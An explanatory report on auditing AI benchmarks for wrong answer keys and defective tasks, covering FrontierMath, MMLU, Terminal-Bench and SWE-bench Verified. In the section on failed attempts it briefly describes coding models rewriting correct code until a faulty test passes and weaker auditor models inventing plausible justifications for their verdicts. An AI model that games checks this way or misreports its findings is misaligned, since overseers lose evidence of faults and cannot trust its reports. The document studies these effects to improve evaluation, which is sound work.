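Epoch AI reported that scores rose "across the board" on version 2, while rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. One setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly rose from 35% to 73% on Tier 4, a large increase given that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

The removals and corrections can only just account for GPT-5.5's rise from 35% to 73% on Tier 4. Before the audit, Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so 35% means 17 solved. Afterward it had 41, so 73% means 30 solved, or 29 if one problem failed to run. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would raise its score only to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Unless GPT-5.5 also did better on unchanged problems, the other 12 or 13 successes would have to come from the 12 corrected problems, nearly all of which must have gone from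 fail to pass.

Both probably happened. Results vary between runs: Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, with somewhat different tools, but eight different problems in total. The audit method could also explain a nearly complete switch from fail to pass. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* reports, again without a source, that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. A model is most likely to detect a wrong reference answer when it has worked out the right one, so the errors it finds will tend to be on problems it can solve. Correcting those errors raises its score more than correcting the same number of randomly chosen errors would. The corrections can still be right, but errors on problems the model can't solve are more likely to remain.

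Fable 5's score suggests that most of the corrected problems are sound. Their answers are hard to guess, and Anthropic should not have had them, because OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Fable 5 failed about 37 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Even if all 37 were among the 123 that Epoch corrected, Fable 5 gave the expected answer to at least two-thirds of the corrected problems. This evidence would be weaker if Epoch had used a closely related Claude model to write the new answers.

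### Settling a dispute by proof or computation

To judge whether snakeflies drink nectar, a reader has to decide how far to trust entomologists' records. Most disputes about a mathematical answer don't require that trust, because anyone who has the problem can work it out again.

Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to cover a 2 × 50 board with dominoes. The counts for boards of increasing length follow the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The author gives the 50th Fibonacci number, 12,586,269,025, and an auditing model gives the 51st, 20,365,011,074. Both numbers look plausible, but a 2 × 2 board has two coverings, with both dominoes upright or both flat, and the author's rule gives only 1, the second Fibonacci number. The author is off by one position in the sequence, and a student can confirm this without knowing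 who gave either answer. A short program could check further by counting the coverings for the first ten boards.

FrontierMath's problems are much harder than this, but reviewers can check many of them the same way, by testing a formula on small cases or computing the answer by a second method. A specific finding also helps, because checking one disputed step takes less time than searching a long solution for an unknown mistake. This may be how reviewers reviewed more than a hundred problems in about a month.

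Computation cannot determine what a problem should have asked. Epoch fixed PLD1 by changing the statement, but changing the reference answer would also have made the two agree. Similarly, mathematics can show that an ambiguous statement has two defensible answers, but the problem's author has to choose between them.

How Epoch AI can update old scores also depends on which part of a problem it repairs. In January 2026, it found a faulty grader in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. It regraded the stored answers to the first problem and found that five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations had answered correctly. Stored answers to the second could not be reused, so Epoch reran the corrected problem, but only on the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two of them solved it.

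Other problems need a proof because no feasible computation gives the answer. Checking the proof brings back some reliance on experts. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce this reliance because a computer verifies each logical step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a newer Epoch benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the benchmark has no private reference answers that could be wrong.

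People still have to check that the Lean statement expresses the original conjecture, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement settles a different question. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems, many with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Lean also restricts which problems a benchmark can include. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason for not using Lean in a separate collection of open problems.

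### Who can check the owner

All of these methods require access to the problems, so outsiders can use them only on the twelve public ones. For the rest, they must rely on Epoch's statement that the old answers were wrong and the new ones are right.

OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Under the agreement described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch can publish results for any model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. An independent review would therefore need consent from a company whose models the benchmark ranks. OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50 of the 300 problems. Before the audit, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI also had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

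Epoch AI was also slow to disclose this relationship. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and it acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the relationship.

None of this suggests that Epoch invented errors to please its funder. Admitting that 42% of its problems had errors was embarrassing, every developer's scores rose, and an Anthropic model finished first. But outsiders can't see whether Epoch rejected valid findings, or whether models and reviewers both missed some errors. As of early December 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections. That is only weak evidence that few errors remain, since Epoch also knew of very few in October 2025.

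Epoch could let outsiders check its judgment without making the remaining problems public. The twelve removed problems no longer count toward any score, so Epoch could publish them with the models' findings and the reviewers' verdicts, with OpenAI's permission where necessary. It could also give outside mathematicians a random sample of the problems still in use, under a confidentiality agreement, and have them solve each one before seeing the reference answer. The sample should include problems that the audit left unchanged.

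## MMLU: errors found beyond an existing expert revision

Unlike FrontierMath's problems, MMLU's questions are public, and outside experts had already reviewed thousands of them before newer models were found to disagree with some of the reference answers. In December 2026, two researchers reported 69 questions on which twelve models all chose the same answer and it differed from the benchmark's. The earlier experts had marked 34 of those 69 reference answers as wrong, about half. Further review found another 29 wrong, bringing the share to at least nine in ten.

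### How experts reviewed 5,700 questions

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. In an online discussion titled *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's first author, commented as "Dan H" and guessed that 1–2% of its labels were wrong.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The result is MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 questions with a verdict on each. The experts worked through four checks in order:

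1. Is the question clear and complete? One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in it.
2. Are the options clear? In some chemistry questions, faulty file conversion had turned part of the question into option A and cut off option D.
3. Is exactly one option correct? If not, the question has either no correct answer or several.
4. Is the correct option also the reference answer? If not, the label is "wrong ground truth".

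Each faulty question gets a single label, so a question that is unclear and also has a wrong reference answer counts as unclear. The experts also looked up the original source where they could. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions and wrong reference answers in about a third. According to one reference answer, the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send US and EU army teams to West Africa.

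Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. They also reported that removing the faulty questions changes model rankings within subjects, but one of their examples cannot be right. They say that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones alone. Even if GPT-4 had received credit for every faulty question, a drop that large would require about 84 of the 100 questions to be faulty, and the paper reports nothing close to that for this subject.

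The 14 experts covered 57 subjects, about four each on average, probably including some outside their own field. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators in five subjects. Cohen's kappa for whether a question had an error ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to a perfect 1.0 in formal logic. Competent reviewers can therefore disagree about a fair number of questions in the softer subjects, and a single reviewer would miss some errors.

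### Sixty-nine unanimous disagreements

Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted their preprint on December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the reference answer.

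One of these questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The reference answer is that both fall. All twelve models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP measures domestic production, and the purchase raises spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already marked 34 of the 69 reference answers as wrong. Yue and Vance identified 29 more errors among the other 35 and left six questions unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the reference answer nor the models' answer.

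| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding alignment with MMLU-Redux | 34 of 69 | 49% |
| Precision after further review | 63 to 69 of 69 | 91% to 100% |
| Known-issue recovery | 34 of 85 | 40% |

Precision is given as a range because six questions are unresolved. The 85 in the last row are the wrong reference answers that MMLU-Redux had identified among the 5,406 questions. The models unanimously opposed only 34 of these, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

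### Had the experts already passed the other 35?

EconoTimes describes the 35 questions as "not covered" by MMLU-Redux. This could mean that the experts never read them, or that they read them and found nothing wrong. The two possibilities lead to very different conclusions:

| | Experts passed the 35 | Experts never read the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions the experts had read | 69 | 34 |
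| Reference answers they had marked wrong | 34 (49%) | 34 (100%) |
| Wrong reference answers they had missed | at least 29 | none known |

If the experts never read the 35 questions, the 49% does not measure how well the audit performed, because half of its findings could not have matched. The 29 new errors would also not reflect on the quality of the expert review.

More likely, the experts had read the 35 questions and found no error in them. The 5,406 questions are 294 fewer than the 5,700 in MMLU-Redux. Yue and Vance may have started from MMLU-Redux and dropped the questions with other faults, such as unclear wording, since those have no single right answer to compare. The 294 dropped questions and the 85 with wrong reference answers would then make 379 faulty questions, or 6.6% of MMLU-Redux, which is close to the published estimate of 6.49%. (The comparison is rough, because that estimate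 is for the whole benchmark, and Gema and colleagues elsewhere put the share of faulty examples above 9%.) It would also be a coincidence if the experts had not read the 35. They would have had to mark the reference answer wrong in every disputed question they did read, while the ones they did not read included six that Yue and Vance could not settle.

Matching the 35 questions against MMLU-Redux by their text would settle this in minutes, since both datasets are public.

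If the experts did pass these 29 wrong reference answers, 114 are now known (85 plus 29), and the experts missed at least a quarter of them. The 114 make up 2% of the 5,700 questions, so Hendrycks's guess of 1–2% may have been about right for wrong answers alone. Most of the 6.49% would then be unclear questions and faulty options.

Adding the new errors to the known list would also raise the models' recovery from 34/85 (40%) to 63/114 (55%). But this improvement would be artificial, like BenchGuard's perfect recovery on ScienceAgentBench, because all 29 additions came from questions the models had flagged.

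Errors missing from MMLU-Redux also affect other audits that use it as their standard. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several signals on 373 questions, of which the experts had labeled 9 as flawed. The best combination flagged 11 questions, including 4 of the 9, for a recall of 44% and a precision of 36%. If two of the seven apparent false alarms were errors the experts had overlooked, precision would rise to 55%. The BIXBench audits had the same problem with findings that matched no expert revision.

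### Who judged the new errors

EconoTimes attributes the verdicts to "researchers' judgment" in one place and mentions "experts" in another, but does not specify who reviewed the 35 questions or whether the reviewers knew the models' answer. The verdicts on the 34 are more independent, because Gema and colleagues had published theirs long before the twelve models' answers were compared.

Anyone who knew why the other 35 questions were listed would also know that twelve models had chosen a different answer from the reference. To blind reviewers to this, Yue and Vance could have mixed in undisputed questions and shown only each question and its options, without marking the reference answer or the models' choice. If Yue and Vance judged the questions themselves and could see the models' answers, some of the 29 verdicts could reflect deference to the models. That would matter less for questions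 like the one about GDP, which a reader can check against a definition, than for questions about ethics or public relations.

MMLU-Redux was public, so models trained after its release could have learned some of the experts' verdicts, which would inflate the recovery of 40%. Such learning would not explain the 29 new errors, which were not in MMLU-Redux.

### Why unanimity misses most of the errors

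Requiring twelve models to give the same answer is strict, because one mistake breaks the agreement. If each model independently chose the right option on 93% of the questions with wrong reference answers, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them (0.93 to the twelfth power). In practice, models tend to err on the same questions, so each model could be less accurate than this and the twelve could still be unanimous on 40%.

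Memorization probably also plays a part. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models scored as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models had learned the published answers during training. A model that reproduces a wrong reference answer gets undeserved credit, and it also keeps the models from unanimously disagreeing with that answer.

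Lowering the threshold finds more suspicious questions but produces many more false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. GPT-5.4, using a search tool limited to authoritative sources, then checked 998 of the flagged questions. It judged the reference answer wrong and the models' answer right in 238 (23.8%), the reference answer correct in 653 (65.4%), and both wrong in 16. The other 91 remained uncertain. Yue and Vance used different benchmarks and models, so the threshold cannot explain the whole difference from their 91%, but agreement among at least half of the models is much weaker evidence than unanimity.

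Requiring unanimity also limits the audit to errors that have little effect on comparisons between models. If all twelve models miss a question, correcting its reference answer to their shared choice raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Correcting a wrong reference answer can change the ranking when models disagree on the question, but an audit that requires unanimity never flags these errors.

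### Questions that stronger models fail

A statistical method can find some of those. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* summarizes a 2025 NeurIPS paper that uses the method to look for ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and grading errors. The method needs only a record of which models got which questions right.

It starts from the assumption, common to most leaderboards, that a model's average score fairly summarizes its ability. If so, models with higher averages should also tend to do better on each question, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious.

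In a hypothetical example, five models have overall scores of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On one question, the two weakest models receive credit and the three strongest do not. The correlation between receiving credit on this question and the overall score is −0.87, whereas a sound question would normally have a positive correlation. The reference answer may be wrong and the weaker models may share the misconception behind it, or the question may be sound and test something the stronger models are bad at. The statistics can't distinguish these explanations, so experts read the flagged questions and decide.

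Across nine benchmarks, the experts found real problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions. That is the best result, so the method's precision on MMLU may be lower. Precision also depends on how many questions the experts read, because the most suspicious ones come first and later ones are more likely to be sound.

This method and unanimity can miss different errors. All twelve of Yue and Vance's models failed each of the 69 disputed questions, so success on any one of these questions cannot correlate with anything. Adding weaker models that sometimes choose the reference answer would make such questions statistically detectable, but the models would no longer be unanimous.

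### When models agree on a wrong answer

Models can be unanimously wrong, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a wrong reference answer than the 91% might suggest. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each question in the medical benchmark MedQA eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) they differed from the reference answer. On a harder, expert-level benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers differed from the reference.

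Some of those 100 reference answers could be wrong, though probably not many. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave MedQA's 1,273 test questions to twelve models and found only 12 that every model got wrong. If both studies used the same questions, as the numbers suggest, then for at least 88 of the 100, at least one of the twelve models gave the reference answer. Most of the 100 therefore look like real mistakes by Qwen3-8B. Eight answers from one model are also much weaker evidence of a wrong reference answer than answers from twelve different models, because all eight come from the same training data and can repeat one misconception.

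Different models share errors too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both missed a question in the image benchmark MMStar, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Wrong reference answers may explain part of this difference, since two models that both correctly reject one will appear to share an error. Still, the researchers describe the 134 questions with unanimous objections only as candidates for human review.

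Shared errors can also come from the text that the models receive. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models check 15,600 annual company filings for certain loan conditions. A full reading found such a condition in about one in twenty of the filings that all four models had marked as having none. Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules the models shared, such as which part of the filing they read. MMLU could produce similar mistakes. Its law questions assume US law without stating it, so if a question follows another country's law, twelve models could all make the same wrong assumption.

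Models should also answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) let models consult one another on 2,000 medical questions. For one of the three models, unanimous but wrong answers rose from 5.4% of questions before consultation to 20.9% afterward. The direction of the results did not change when the researchers removed 192 questions from the larger benchmark because their reference answers looked doubtful.

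The evidence for the 29 new MMLU errors comes from the review of each question, and the unanimous vote only identified which questions to review. The same vote could easily have much lower precision on a harder benchmark, where models fail more questions that have no errors.

### A model as the only judge

Nananukul and Kejriwal had a model judge the reference answers without human adjudication. The twelve models they tested, half of them small, had all failed on the same 107 of 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models had chosen the same wrong option.

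The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received these 107 questions along with 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly. The researchers shuffled the questions and did not tell the auditor which group a question came from or what any model had answered. For each question, the auditor chose its own answer before rating the reference answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the reference answer, then examined each objection. An objection stood only if this reviewer agreed with it.

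| Verdict after both reviews | All twelve failed (107) | Leading models disagreed (445) | All twelve succeeded (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Outdated answer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another option equally defensible | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or flawed | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| Total objections | 65 (61%) | 60 (13%) | 0 |

The auditor called only 19 of the 107 reference answers (18%) wrong or outdated, so the 65 objections do not amount to 65 wrong answers. The second reviewer agreed with the models on 45 of the 94 questions where at least eight models had given the same answer. Model agreement was thus a poorer guide on these medical questions than unanimity was on MMLU. Most of the models were weaker, and some of the questions require a judgment between "yes" and "maybe".

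Hiding the other models' answers kept the auditor from following the majority. That is better blinding than many human reviews have, but it can't remove a misconception the auditor shares with the majority. Claude comes from a different company than the twelve models, but that may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

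The 60 control questions are limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Zero objections in 60 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%, and even the weakest models could answer these questions. An auditor might accept the reference answer to every easy question and still object to a correct answer to a difficult one. Sound but difficult questions with answers confirmed by specialists would have been better controls.

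Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the audit as model-based and released the disputed questions for clinicians to review. Removing all 125 questions slightly separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied, and the other ten models kept their places in the ranking.

Other researchers have used model failures only to choose which questions people should check. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 questions and sent experts a selection that included the 20 questions the fewest models had answered correctly. A decision required at least three votes and a two-thirds majority. The panel removed two questions and returned 19 for revision, so at least one of the 21 faulty questions was not among the 20 hardest.

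*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked the original exam materials for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The check confirmed that two reference answers, both from the same high-school exam, were wrong. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

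## SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench: published corrections used as the answer key

The experts behind MMLU-Redux had no control over MMLU itself. Benchmarks for coding agents, however, are usually in public code repositories, where the maintainers fix faults and publish new versions. Each fix records a defect that the maintainers have acknowledged. Researchers can therefore run an automated audit on the version from before the fixes, without access to the later changes, and count how many of the acknowledged defects it reports.

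Using published corrections as the answer key combines author confirmation with a list independent of the audit. The maintainers decide what counts as a defect, as ScienceAgentBench's authors did, but they don't choose from findings that auditors sent them. Fixing a fault also takes work and can change published scores, so maintainers have little reason to fix one they doubt.

### From a repair to an item on the list

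Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model must complete at a computer's command line. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that the tasks had received an average of three hours of human review each. Buchanan and colleagues report that within months of the benchmark's release, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defects. The maintainers collected their fixes in one pull request, number 53, and published the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

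Turning such a change into an answer key takes judgment. Wang and colleagues did this to test Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), the system behind their audit of 34,285 tasks. They report that the pull request covers 22 tasks. They set aside four whose changes they considered routine maintenance, and split the changes to the other 18 into 21 defects. ABA, which could also read records of agents' attempts, identified the root cause of 14 of the 21 (66.7%).

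That figure depends on small decisions about which defects to list. In two of the four excluded tasks, the maintainers had fixed a fault that made valid runs exhaust the machine's memory, which Buchanan and colleagues would class as an environment defect. Adding those two faults gives 14 of 23, or 61%. One of the 21 listed defects is a dependence on a live website. ABA received credit for finding it, although Wang and colleagues note that the pull request did not address it. Removing that defect and keeping the two memory faults lowers recovery to 13 of 22, or 59%.

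Wang and colleagues describe the maintainers' fixes as "entirely independent of our findings". The fixes were independent of ABA, but not of automated auditing in general. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 tasks. Fourteen of the repairs came from Buchanan and colleagues' model-assisted audit, 11 from a corrected version by the company Z.ai, and five from public reports, with two tasks appearing in more than one source. ABA's 67% therefore partly measures agreement between two model-based audits, both of which used Claude Opus 4.6.

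Buchanan and colleagues' audit helped produce the list of repaired tasks, but it missed some of them when rerun. Measured against the final release, the rerun had 71.4% recall and 57.1% precision. These percentages are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired.

### Flagging a task and naming its fault

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* turns this method into a benchmark for auditors, called Task Verification Bench. Its answer key consists of defects that coding benchmarks' authors acknowledged when they released updates. An agent receives only the original task files and has to find the defect. It gets credit only if it identifies the same root cause as the answer key, because maintainers need to know what is wrong with a task to repair it.

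The Terminal-Bench task `query-optimize` shows why an audit needs to identify the right defect. The task has an unstated rule that the database file must stay identical. An obvious way to speed up a database query is to add an index, but this changes the file, so the solution fails. Suppose an audit flags the task because the instruction doesn't say how fast the query must be. Researchers who only count flagged tasks would record a success, since the task is defective, even though the audit misdiagnosed the defect. If a maintainer then only added a target time to the instruction, the solution with the index would still fail.

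That example is hypothetical, but ABA produced a real case of a partly correct diagnosis. The task `caffe-cifar-10` requires building Caffe, an older deep learning program. Wang and colleagues list two defects in it. The location of a configuration file was ambiguous, and the test accepted only builds made with `make`, so it rejected valid ones made with `cmake`. ABA found only the first defect. Scoring by task gives ABA full credit here, but a maintainer who fixed only what it reported would still have a test that rejects valid builds.

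In Task Verification Bench, counting a defective task as detected whenever an audit flagged it, even for the wrong fault, overstated true detection by up to 54 percentage points. An audit that seems to catch 90% of the defective tasks could correctly identify the fault in as few as 36%. An audit that flags every task would have perfect recall by this count.

The baseline system, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, matched the root cause of 35–60% of the defects, depending on whether the test set was SWE-bench or one of two separate groups of Terminal-Bench tasks. ABA's 67% on Terminal-Bench is slightly higher but not directly comparable, because ABA could read agents' attempts and was scored against a different list. Buchanan and colleagues' 71.4% is even less comparable, because it counts flagged tasks rather than matched root causes.

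*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that models can reduce human work on defects visible in the text of a task, while faults in the infrastructure still need human experts. Wang and colleagues' verdicts on the 21 Terminal-Bench defects fit this when sorted by category:

| Part of the task | Defects on the list | Root cause found by ABA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 |
| Scoring | 7 | 3 |
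| Environment | 4 | 2 |

ABA found nine of the ten instruction defects but only five of the other eleven defects, though these numbers are small. A list made up mostly of incomplete instructions, like the one for BIXBench, will therefore tend to make an auditor look better at finding defects than it is.

### Whose mistake is a failed attempt?

Task Verification Bench found that letting GPT-5.4 run the tests as well as read them created a new problem. The model tended to attribute failures to its own code rather than to the benchmark, an effect the paper calls self-attribution anchoring. A plausible explanation is that coding models learn from many examples in which a failing test means the code is wrong. If the model then rewrites correct code until it passes a faulty test, the evidence of the fault disappears. Gemini tended to avoid this mistake, and the paper concludes that the choice of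 model matters more than the design of the auditing pipeline.

*Verifying the Verifiers* reports the opposite error. A model examined agents' failed attempts and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. Weaker models attributed too many failures to the task, inventing plausible justifications for what the agent had done. These false alarms lower an auditor's precision, whereas anchoring lowers its recall by making it miss defects. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code, agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.83.

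Wang and colleagues looked for signs that ABA was flagging tasks just because agents had failed them. On eight benchmarks, giving it records of agents' attempts raised the share of tasks with a major finding by an average of 8.5 percentage points. If failure were the only reason for the additional findings, they should have been concentrated in tasks that the agents failed. On most of the benchmarks they were not, and ABA also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agents had passed. This is evidence that ABA wasn't simply treating failure as a sign of a faulty task, but it doesn't show that the findings on failed tasks are correct.

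### How far the evidence for Auto Benchmark Audit reaches

In ABA, one agent downloads a benchmark, whatever its format, and writes a script that arranges each task's files in a standard way. A second agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in the main audit, then reads the files for one task and reports faults. It judges severity by considering five hypothetical experienced developers who see only the instruction. A fault is major if they could not work out what the tests require, however expert they were, and minor if they could with some effort. An audit costs about $0.60 per task.

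Across the 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major finding ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, with 25.7% overall. Wang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the findings are real:

| Check | Items checked | Exact match or fully correct | Including partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of defects from pull request 53 | 21 | 14 (67%) | 17 (81%) |
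| Findings on seven other Terminal-Bench tasks | 11 | 8 (73%) | 9 (82%) |
| Major findings, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 41 (73%) | 51 (91%) |
| Minor findings, same 12 benchmarks | 30 | 19 (63%) | 25 (83%) |
| Major findings on SWE-bench Verified, with agents' attempts | 25 | 23 (92%) | 24 (96%) |

The partial figure in the first row is generous because Wang and colleagues counted a partial match if ABA had observed the problem, even where it had not filed a formal finding.

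The other rows depend on human reviewers, whom Wang and colleagues call domain experts. In their account of the check they do not say how many there were or what they specialized in, and they report no measure of agreement. With one verdict per finding and no measure of how often a second expert would have disagreed, the 73% is hard to interpret. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of about 60% to 83%. (An appendix puts the number of major findings at 54, but no whole number out of 54 gives 73%.)

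The sample also leaves out medical and safety benchmarks, the two fields where ABA reported the most major findings (45% of the total). Wang and colleagues drew it from 12 prominent benchmarks, mainly in coding, computer use, reasoning and professional work. In some medical and safety benchmarks, ABA flagged nearly every task, including 195 of 200 in ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. A single real fault in a shared scoring program could cause this, but so could a single mistake in the script that prepared the files. The 73% therefore can't be used to correct the 25.7%.

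Upstream corrections support an even smaller part of the audit. ABA made 24 findings on the tasks that pull request 53 changed, and 14 (58%) exactly matched a listed defect. The only other upstream evidence comes from two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI used to illustrate unfair tests. ABA flagged both as major without searching the web. But OpenAI presumably chose them because the faults were clear, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 seven weeks after OpenAI's post, so the model may have seen the post in training. Outside these two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested ABA on the lists that Tu and colleagues compiled. With the same model, ABA matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13, and each found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects.

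### Two other claims of agreement with experts

*AgentSuite* presents COBA, an automated audit for agent benchmarks that combines rule-based checks with review by a model. Like BenchGuard, COBA looks for mismatches between connected parts of a task, here the user's request, the tools, the expected actions and the scoring rules. According to the paper's lay summary, COBA "closely matches expert human reviewers". This may only mean that COBA and the experts flagged the same tasks, which could hide a lot of disagreement about causes, as the 54-point gap in Task Verification Bench shows. If the experts saw COBA's findings first, they may also have deferred to some of them. Judging the claim requires the number of root-cause matches and the rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

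Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) do report agreement between annotators in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, but it measures something narrower than it appears to. They audited a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines that must produce tables with the right values. In 81 failed tasks, 660 columns did not match the reference. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each mismatch, and one data engineer reviewed all its reports and sorted the mismatches by cause. Three annotators then sorted a sample of 50 columns. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.85 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

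The annotators worked only from the model's reports and a set of instructions. Their agreement shows that people who read the same diagnosis put it in the same category, but they could also have agreed on how to categorize a mistaken diagnosis. The data engineer found no report whose central diagnosis needed correction. Either the model's diagnoses were very accurate, or the engineer trusted them too readily, which is known as automation bias.

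Running the queries provides a partial check. For 630 of the 660 columns, the model found a database query that reproduced the reference values exactly. This shows how the values could have arisen, but the verdict on who was at fault depends on whether the task description called for that query, which is still a matter of interpretation. The model found no such query for the other 30 columns, and human experts also disagreed about what the values should be, so Zanoli and colleagues removed those columns.

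The result can also seem larger or smaller depending on the unit. Zanoli and colleagues attribute at least one error to the benchmark in 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks, but they attribute only 33% of the mismatched columns to it. After the corrections, the same agent's successes rose from 46 to 66 of the 203 required tables.

### SWE-bench Verified after eighteen months

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. To qualify, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. Three developers rated the severity of two flaws in each problem from 0 to 3: a vague description and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one developer rated either flaw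 2 or higher. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

In February 2026, OpenAI re-audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. After a second team rechecked every issue the engineers raised, 82 of the problems (59.4%) still counted as faulty. None of the three original reviewers had rated any of these 82 as severely flawed, though one such rating would have removed the problem.

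The review was good enough for comparing models in 2024 but not for comparing the best models in early 2026, because the models had improved while the problems stayed the same. In 2024, the best result that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o was 33.2%, which left about 334 failures. Even if GPT-4o failed all 82 faulty problems, they made up no more than a quarter of its failures, and nothing distinguished them from problems that were too hard. By early 2026 the top score was 80.9%, which left about 95 failures, so the 82 faulty problems could account for most of them.

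Some of the faults had also begun to give an advantage to models that saw the original fix in training, instead of making every model fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

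The 59.4% is not the share of SWE-bench Verified that is defective, because an overly strict test makes models fail, and OpenAI selected problems that a model failed. A hypothetical benchmark with the same sample shows how much this can matter:

| | Failed often, so audited | Solved consistently, not audited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Sound | 56 | 344 | 400 |
| Total | 138 | 362 | 500 |
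| Share defective | 59% | 5% | 20% |

The audited column matches OpenAI's result, although only a fifth of the benchmark is defective. The real figure is at least 16.4% (82 of 500) and, based on the audit alone, could be as high as 88.8% if all 362 unaudited problems were defective. It is probably near the lower end, at least for strict tests, but problems with lenient tests are more likely to be among the 362. The selection of problems for the audit also explains how Epoch AI could describe SWE-bench Verified's error rate as "relatively low" without contradicting OpenAI, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

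OpenAI's result also sets an upper limit on ABA's recovery, without any matching of descriptions. Working from the task files alone, ABA reported major faults in 21 of the 500 problems and minor ones in another 36. It therefore missed at least 25 of the 82 problems that the engineers found defective, or at least 61 if only its major findings count. ABA's version with access to agents' attempts may do better.

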